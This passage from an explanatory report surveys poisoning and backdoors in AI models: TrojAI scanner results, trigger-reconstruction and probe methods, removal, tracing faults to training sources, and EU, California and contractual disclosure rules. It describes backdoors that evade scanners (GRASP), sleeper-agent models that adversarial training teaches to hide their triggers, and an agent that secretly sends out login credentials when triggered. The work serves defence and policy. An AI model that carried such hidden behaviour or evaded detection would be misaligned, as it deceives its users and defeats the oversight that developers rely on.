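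Using more teachers also raises the chance that at least one is faulty. If each has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, the chance for a group of five is 4.9 percent. Developers can ask several teachers the same question and keep only the answers they agree on, but this multiplies the cost of generating data and misses errors that the teachers share. A cheaper precaution against hidden traits is to choose a teacher with a different base model from the student's, because these traits mostly did not pass between model families in the number-list experiments.

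### How scanners look for backdoors

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't check its training data, so they have to examine the model. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches, trigger reconstruction and weight analysis.

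Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, works backwards from the misbehaviour. For an image classifier f, the scanner looks for a small change δ that makes the classifier give many different images x the same label t. It minimises

Σ L(f(x + δ), t) + λ × ‖δ‖

where L is the error in producing label t, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and λ sets the penalty for a large one. The scanner repeats this for every label. A clean classifier normally needs a large change before it labels every picture a stop sign. A backdoored one may need only a small patch, because it learned that shortcut in training, so a label with an unusually small δ is suspect.

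Words are harder to search because they can't change gradually. One TrojAI team got around this by mixing them. Its method, DBS, gives word i in the dictionary a score zᵢ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The scanner feeds the model a weighted blend of all the words and adjusts the scores to make the model misbehave. It then gradually lowers the temperature τ, which pushes the weights towards a single word. Starting with a low temperature would trap the search in a poor solution.

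BAIT, a scanner from a team led by Purdue University, checks language models that write whole answers by searching for the planted answer instead of the trigger. It tries each word in the model's vocabulary as the first word of that answer, placing it after many ordinary prompts and checking what the model predicts next. If the model has memorised a fixed answer, the right first word tends to bring out the rest whatever the prompt was, whereas a clean model's prediction depends on the prompt. BAIT flags the model if any first word leads to a nearly certain continuation.

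Weight analysis looks for signs of poisoning in a model's weights, without running the model. Researchers train a simple classifier on the weights of many models known to be clean or poisoned. A network's internal units can change places without affecting what it does, so the same weight may be in different positions in two equivalent models. Sorting the weights by size removes this problem but also discards useful information about position. On small digit-recognition networks trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the detection score from 0.54 to 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one type of network that started from shared pretrained weights, sorting lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80, presumably because the units were already lined up.

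Activation analysis examines the numbers inside a model while it processes text. The simplest version is a linear probe. If h is the list of internal values at some layer, the researchers average h over inputs that set off the backdoor and over inputs that don't, and subtract:

d = average(h, backdoor active) − average(h, backdoor inactive)

A new input is suspicious if its h points strongly in the direction d, as measured by the product d · h. The TrojAI evaluators tested such probes on 40 poisoned language models. Using the best layer for each backdoor, they got an average score of 0.935. Most of the signal was present by the fourth layer. But to build the probes they needed examples containing the real trigger, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

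### What TrojAI found

TrojAI tested its scanners in competitive rounds. Teams submitted programs, and the evaluators ran them on hidden sets of clean and poisoned models. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. These are the best results that Reese and colleagues list for trigger reconstruction and related methods in six of the rounds:

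| Round | Type of model | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions about a passage | 0.92 |
| February 2023 | Finding objects in images | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Recognising hostile network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 |

Four teams got a perfect score in the language-model round. The Purdue team also tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, including three the team had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods the team had adapted to the task.

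Yet the same report calls large language models a "security crisis" and describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. The scanners probably did well because the test was easy. The backdoors in the April 2024 round had fixed triggers and fixed answers, and a model qualified only if every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the evaluators ran the four perfect scanners on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. That sample is small, and in an earlier round of question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered most scanners' AUC by less than 0.05. Weaker backdoors still matter, because an attacker who can try many times may be satisfied with one that works only occasionally.

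BAIT looks for a fixed answer, so it should work on a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted, which always produces nearly the same command. It has no such answer to find if the backdoor makes the model write code with a different security flaw each time or become hostile to one politician.

Backdoor scanners sometimes flag models that nobody has tampered with. A network may learn by accident that cows always appear on grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted one. TrojAI's researchers call such shortcuts "natural trojans", and scanners had persistent trouble telling them apart from deliberate backdoors. The difference matters to a developer trying to find out whether a supplier carried out an attack, but it may not matter to a user who wants to avoid any exploitable model.

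Scanners also tended to work only on the kinds of models they were built for. Several early ones did well on their own round but poorly on models from earlier or later rounds. Weight analysis needs reference models, which are practical to train for small classifiers but not for the largest language models. Weight analysis also failed in the February 2023 round, where the linear method's AUC was at most 0.56. Combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

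Attackers can adapt to searches of the kind described above. Researchers in the programme developed GRASP, a method of training backdoors that got past them without becoming less effective.

Reese and colleagues report that tests of models from public repositories have not found coordinated attacks on widely used AI systems. This is only mildly reassuring, given how the best scanners did on weak backdoors. The programme also did not cover most models with more than seven billion parameters.

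### Newer scanners for language models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test a more realistic situation. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy for comparison and doesn't know the trigger.

The most successful method, also the crudest, was to add each of about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments to some 150 test prompts and rank the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. Instead they found strings that made the model misbehave in general, which they would also find on many clean models.

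These results overstate what a defender could do, because the team put the real trigger on the list of candidates and tested each candidate in the position used in training. The search is also practical only for very short triggers. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers from each model, and testing every pair of candidates would require 86 billion.

A high score doesn't prove that a candidate is the trigger, either. In one backdoored model, the trigger ranked first, but 97 percent of random candidates also produced the bad behaviour, so its rank was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues made triggers easier to distinguish by measuring how each candidate affected the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. Planted triggers weakened this link much more than most of the misleading candidates did. The method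 section sets the cut-off at 0.70, but the main result uses 0.80. The researchers may therefore have fitted the cut-off to these models, and it needs a test on new ones.

For most of the models, 10 percent of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, far more than someone posting on the web could arrange. One type of attack used no trigger word and made the model respond negatively whenever a particular person came up. A defender searching through words would find this attack only if they already suspected that person's name.

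Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, also from 2026, can find a trigger without a list that contains it. It relies on models memorising some of their poisoned examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and internal attention. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. For six models that wrote insecure code, it found a working trigger in most but not all.

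Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 21 percent, the chance of no false alarms would be 0.79¹³, or about 5 percent. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues also say that the scanner assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, and does not extend to triggers that vary or appear elsewhere.

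Other tools monitor a model while it runs. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes linear probes that predicted when a backdoored model would misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some were built from general pairs of contrasting statements that did not include the trigger, which removes the main obstacle in the TrojAI test. However, researchers had again backdoored the models themselves. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, compared the meaning of a model's answers with a normal baseline. They caught 85 percent of the bad answers with no false alarms, but tested only one backdoored model.

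### Removing a backdoor

If a scanner recovers the trigger, the developer can train the model to behave normally when the trigger is present. The Purdue team did this with triggers that DBS had reconstructed, and reduced the attack success rate in text classifiers from 98.7 to 5.8 percent.

Developers who don't know the trigger usually try to remove a backdoor with more training on clean data, but this has worked poorly. The agent backdoor survived all three stages of clean post-training. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them, can make the problem worse. Reese and colleagues note that in Hubinger's *Sleeper Agents* experiments, it sometimes hid the backdoor by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Latent adversarial training, a variant, alters the model's internal values instead of its input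 and trains it to behave well despite the changes. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

SEAM, a more drastic method from TrojAI, first retrains a classifier on randomly labelled examples until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its proper task. Training it on a small set of correctly labelled examples then restores that ability. This worked well for image and text classifiers. It seems unlikely to work for a general-purpose language model, because no small set of examples could restore everything such a model has learned.

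Another approach is pruning, which deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer of them than ordinary abilities do. TrojAI's measure for judging removal, called fidelity, allows for the damage:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of ordinary performance kept)

Hughes and colleagues pruned models that had learned to obey harmful requests when they saw a trigger. They measured ordinary performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 0.25. The fidelity values here follow from their approximate averages:

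| Half of these removed | Attack success, from 21% | MMLU score, from about 0.58 | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 10% | About 0.44 | 0.39 |
| MLP layers | 7% | About 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Individual weights across the model | 2% | About 0.30 | 0.47 |

The last row shows a weakness in the fidelity measure. The model scores 0.30 on MMLU, barely better than guessing, yet its fidelity is almost as high as that of the model in the row above. None of these models would be much use. Pruning failed completely on backdoors that made answers hostile. After the team removed 90 percent of the network, MMLU fell to chance, but the attack success rate rose from 46 percent to between 61 and 81 percent.

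Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, since developers cannot be certain that a treated model is clean. Retraining without the bad source is more reliable, if the developer knows which source it was.

### Tracing a behaviour to its source

Investigators start looking for the source by searching the training text. The Allen Institute's OlmoTrace tool finds passages in its models' training data that match an answer word for word. It could quickly locate a copied falsehood or a planted command. Microsoft's scanner might also help, since investigators can search for any fragments of poison it recovers. They can't use text search to explain behaviour whose cause looks unrelated to it, such as a preference for owls that came from lists of numbers.

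A second method estimates how much each document contributed. Let f be the probability that the model produces the bad answer. One training step on document z changes the weights by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size and L the prediction error, so f changes by about

−η × ∇f · ∇L(z)

Documents with large positive values pushed the model towards the bad answer. An investigator can add up each document's values across copies of the model saved during training. Computing the values for every document takes about as much work as training on all the data once more, so in practice the investigator needs a shortlist of documents. The estimate also treats each document separately, but if 250 documents plant a backdoor together, removing any one may change very little.

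The most direct way to find which source caused a fault is to leave sources out and train again. If one of 64 sources is responsible, a developer could find it in six runs by halving the list each time. At the estimated 2.75 million dollars to train Olmo 3, six runs would cost 16.5 million. Using small models would be cheaper but might not show the fault, since the agent backdoor was much weaker in the smallest model than in the largest.

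### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a model only the access that its task requires. An agent that can't connect to unknown servers can't download an attacker's script, whatever triggers its backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in agents, shows why checking only the written replies is not enough. The agent gives the user the same answer with or without the trigger, but when the system date is 2026 it also makes a call that sends out login credentials. The defences tested in the study therefore inspect the calls. Restricting access limits the damage but leaves the backdoor in the weights, where it can take effect again if someone later gives the model wider access.

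## Laws, standards and contracts

Checking data often requires records that only the supplier has, such as who wrote an answer or which crawl a page came from. Laws and contracts can force suppliers to share some of those records. Official guidance isn't binding, but buyers may copy its recommendations into their contracts.

### The European training summary

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Any company that places one on the EU market must publish a summary of the content it used for training, even if it gives the model away. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form, which covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. The amount of detail depends on the source:

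| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" one, with a link if possible, and a general description of the rest |
| The developer's own crawl | The crawler's name, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether such licences exist, and whether they cover text, images or other material |
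| Private datasets from other companies | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Synthetic data | The names of general-purpose models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any others |
| Human labels that the developer ordered | A description in words |

The entry on synthetic data is the most useful for tracing faults. Hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same base, and a reader who knows which model generated the data (the teacher) can often check whether the two models share one. The form also has a place for a link to the teacher's own summary, so a reader could trace a fault back another step.

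Poisoned web pages would mostly go unnoticed. A developer must name a public dataset only if it is large, meaning that it exceeds 3 percent of all the public data of its type. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04 percent of the Olmo 3 mix, so a developer with a similar mix could leave them unnamed, even though a timed malicious edit could enter the training data through them. The list of domains covers only the developer's own crawling, so a developer that relies on Common Crawl reports it as a public dataset and need not list any sites.

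The form does not require the names of labelling firms either, so after the Mercor breach a customer could not have used the summaries to find out which models were trained on Mercor's data. The highest box for the amount of text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens and a training set of 300 trillion would be reported in the same box.

The Commission left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the broad ranges and calls for precise figures on size, composition and provenance.

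The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. This must cover where the data came from and how the developer cleaned it and looked for unsuitable sources, so it is more likely than the public summary to reveal weak checks. Developers of free, open models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

For models with systemic risk, the most advanced ones, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists four more duties: notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, reporting incidents and protecting cybersecurity. These duties could reveal an intruder who altered weights or stored data. But a developer with excellent cybersecurity could still train on a poisoned web page, because an attacker can poison a page by posting a comment, without breaking into any system.

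### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office can check whether a developer filled in the form properly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish.

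Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five of the required public summaries by 12 January 2026 and graded them on 242 measures. None came from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The same researchers report in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that the summary for the Swiss model Apertus got straight As and that only the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. Small teams managed to produce summaries, so cost is a poor excuse for the large companies that did not.

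AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives a count for early August. It grades most summaries C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. Most developers named Common Crawl without saying which crawls they had used, and none listed the sites they had crawled themselves. The paper lists a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. A reader trying to trace Olmo 3's synthetic data would therefore have no summaries from Alibaba or DeepSeek to consult, though summaries for those companies' models from before August 2025 are not yet due. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives a later, undated count of 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one.

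AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* grades OpenAI's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, mainly because OpenAI gave general information where the form encourages more detail. A low grade does not prove that a company broke the law.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety and security and another sent to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined informal talks with the office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. The 24 August date in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* is therefore more likely.

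*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Campaigners were urging the Commission to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted it to verify what developers report, since the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations.

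PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a complaints channel for companies that build on someone else's model. Such a company may be the first to notice a fault inherited from that model, so its complaint could reveal more than a training summary does.

### California's law

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, whether free or paid. *Civil Code section 3111*, as published by Public.Law, requires developers to post documentation on their websites, including a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether the developer cleaned it, and any use of synthetic data. Anyone who substantially modifies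 a system, for example by fine-tuning it, also counts as a developer.

On a strict reading, the phrase "sources or owners" would make developers disclose more about data vendors than the European form does. But Conventus Law notes that the law does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. A developer can also truthfully report that it cleaned the data without saying whether it checked for poisoning. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such laws leave the practices and reasoning behind a dataset hidden. For poisoning, those details matter more than the list of sources, because almost all developers use data from the same web.

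### Official guidance

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA. It is voluntary and mainly for organisations that use AI, such as federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies recommend hashing and signing data on arrival, recording every later change in a signed database, and stopping a training run if the database fails its check. A developer that followed this advice would notice if an intruder altered a vendor's data after delivery.

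The agencies also advise buyers to consider requiring a certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". A supplier could truthfully sign this without ever having checked for poisoned data. The agencies add that suppliers should ideally provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results, which would give buyers much stronger assurance.

Some of the advice fits poorly with later experiments. When there are few poisoned examples, the agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber them. The 250-document experiment, published five months later, showed that this can fail against a simple backdoor, though it may still help against false claims. The agencies also treat abrupt changes in a system's performance as a sign of attack, but a backdoor can leave performance unchanged until someone supplies the trigger.

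Their strictest recommendation is that organisations that cannot properly check web-crawled data should not use it for now. Most language-model developers would struggle to comply because they depend on such data as heavily as the Olmo 3 team, whose pretraining mix was 76.1 percent Common Crawl web pages.

Guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, and from OWASP covers data poisoning but does not require anyone to publish anything. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies attacks by the stage of learning, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can control. It separates poisoning that makes a model generally unreliable from poisoning that affects chosen inputs or plants a backdoor. A buyer can use these shared terms to specify which attacks a supplier must test for. OWASP's entries on supply chains and poisoning are closer to a checklist, and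 recommend vetting data vendors, tracking where data came from and keeping an inventory of components.

### A bill of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. A company that kept one could search it for the malicious LiteLLM version instead of inspecting every computer. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, also cover models and datasets. Their fields include a component's name, version, supplier, licence and hash. For datasets, developers can also record how the data was collected and processed, its size, its known biases, and whether it contains sensitive personal information.

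An entry for a developer that used Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Common Crawl, October 2026 crawl |
| Supplier | Common Crawl |
| Collection | Automated crawl of public web pages |
| Size | 2.16 billion pages before filtering |
| Hashes | SHA-256 value for each downloaded file, in an attached list |
| Licence | Common Crawl's terms of use; page owners keep their copyright |
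| Processing | Text extraction, English filter, duplicate removal, quality filter; code version attached |
| Personal information | Likely |
| Known problems | Model-written pages; hidden instructions on some pages |
| Used in | Pretraining of model A, version 1 |

Every line of the bill of materials could be accurate even if 250 of the pages, or about one in 8.6 million, were poisoned. The hashes would match because the pages were already poisoned when Common Crawl saved them. The bill of materials becomes useful once someone discovers the poison, because the developer can then use it to find every model that used this crawl.

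Tools often fill in these bills from model cards, but Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 44.2 percent of models on Hugging Face had a card. A bill for any of the others would have blank fields for training data unless someone asked the uploader.

### What a contract with a data vendor can do

A buyer can use a contract to get details that the law doesn't require a vendor to publish. The contract can include a warranty, which is a promise that makes the vendor liable for damages if it proves false. For example, the vendor might warrant that people wrote the answers without a model and that it had the right to sell them. An audit clause would let the buyer inspect work logs and payments. In the Chinese order that students ended up filling, the payment records would have shown that no experts were doing the work.

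The contract can also require the vendor to name its subcontractors and give each worker a permanent code number. The buyer could then limit how much data any one worker supplies, and find all the data from a suspected worker without knowing that person's name.

Contracts often require prompt notice of a data breach. For training data, the notice should include any chance that an intruder changed files, since a report of stolen data doesn't show whether this happened. Both sides should also keep a hashed copy of each delivery, with a record of who wrote what, for as long as any model trained on it is in use. Long storage is risky, however, because the records may contain personal information that hackers could steal.

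If a buyer receives data in 2026 and discovers a backdoor in 2028, a one-year warranty would have expired. Even under a longer warranty, the buyer would have to show that the poison was in the data on delivery, not added later, and that it caused the backdoor. If the buyer mixed equal amounts of data from four equally suspect vendors and kept no records of which vendor supplied what, each vendor is 25 percent likely to be responsible, which is below the threshold of more than 50 percent that civil courts usually require.

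Retained copies of the data would help if investigators could recognise the poisoned text, but less so if the fault came from a teacher model's innocent-looking answers or if the same text was also in the web crawl. The buyer could repeat post-training without one vendor's data, which costs much less than repeating the whole training run, but a change in the result might be due to chance.

Contracts also commonly cap the vendor's liability at the price of the order. For the Chinese order of 100,000 items, the cap would be 5 million yuan, or about 700,000 dollars. Retraining a model like Olmo 3 would cost about 2.75 million dollars, nearly four times as much, not counting any harm to users. A higher cap would give vendors more reason to check their data, but small vendors might go bankrupt before paying. People who download a free model usually have even less protection, because common open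 licences exclude warranties.

### How much developers should disclose

Disclosure lets outsiders find faults the developer missed or kept quiet about, as David Thiel did with LAION-5B. Rights holders and privacy regulators also need to know which sources a developer used. AI Accountability Lab notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, yet Anthropic's summary gave no information about scraped domains.

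Blankvoort and colleagues say developers shared more until competition and the wish to avoid liability made them secretive. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores large developers out of 100, supports this. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The 2025 edition used different indicators and added companies, so not all of the fall is due to companies changing their behaviour. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal.

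Developers have reason to fear lawsuits if they disclose their data sources, since the list gives claimants evidence. When disclosure is voluntary, the most open company takes the greatest legal risk. A duty that applied equally to everyone would reduce that disadvantage. Developers also fear that competitors will copy them, especially if they disclose the exact proportions of a training mix and how they selected the data. Competitors learn little from knowing that a model used Common Crawl.

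Disclosure could also help attackers. Carlini and colleagues' attack on image datasets worked because the addresses were public, and a list of the sites a developer values most would show an attacker where to buy a domain or post comments. Secrecy protects less against an attacker who posts on thousands of ordinary pages, as in Graf and colleagues' experiment, because that attacker doesn't need the list.

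The Commission recommends that developers voluntarily tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain. This would answer many copyright questions without developers having to publish a full list of domains. But an attacker who owned a website could make the same request to confirm that a developer had collected its pages. Giving the full list only to a regulator or an independent auditor would avoid that problem, though far fewer people could then check it for faults.
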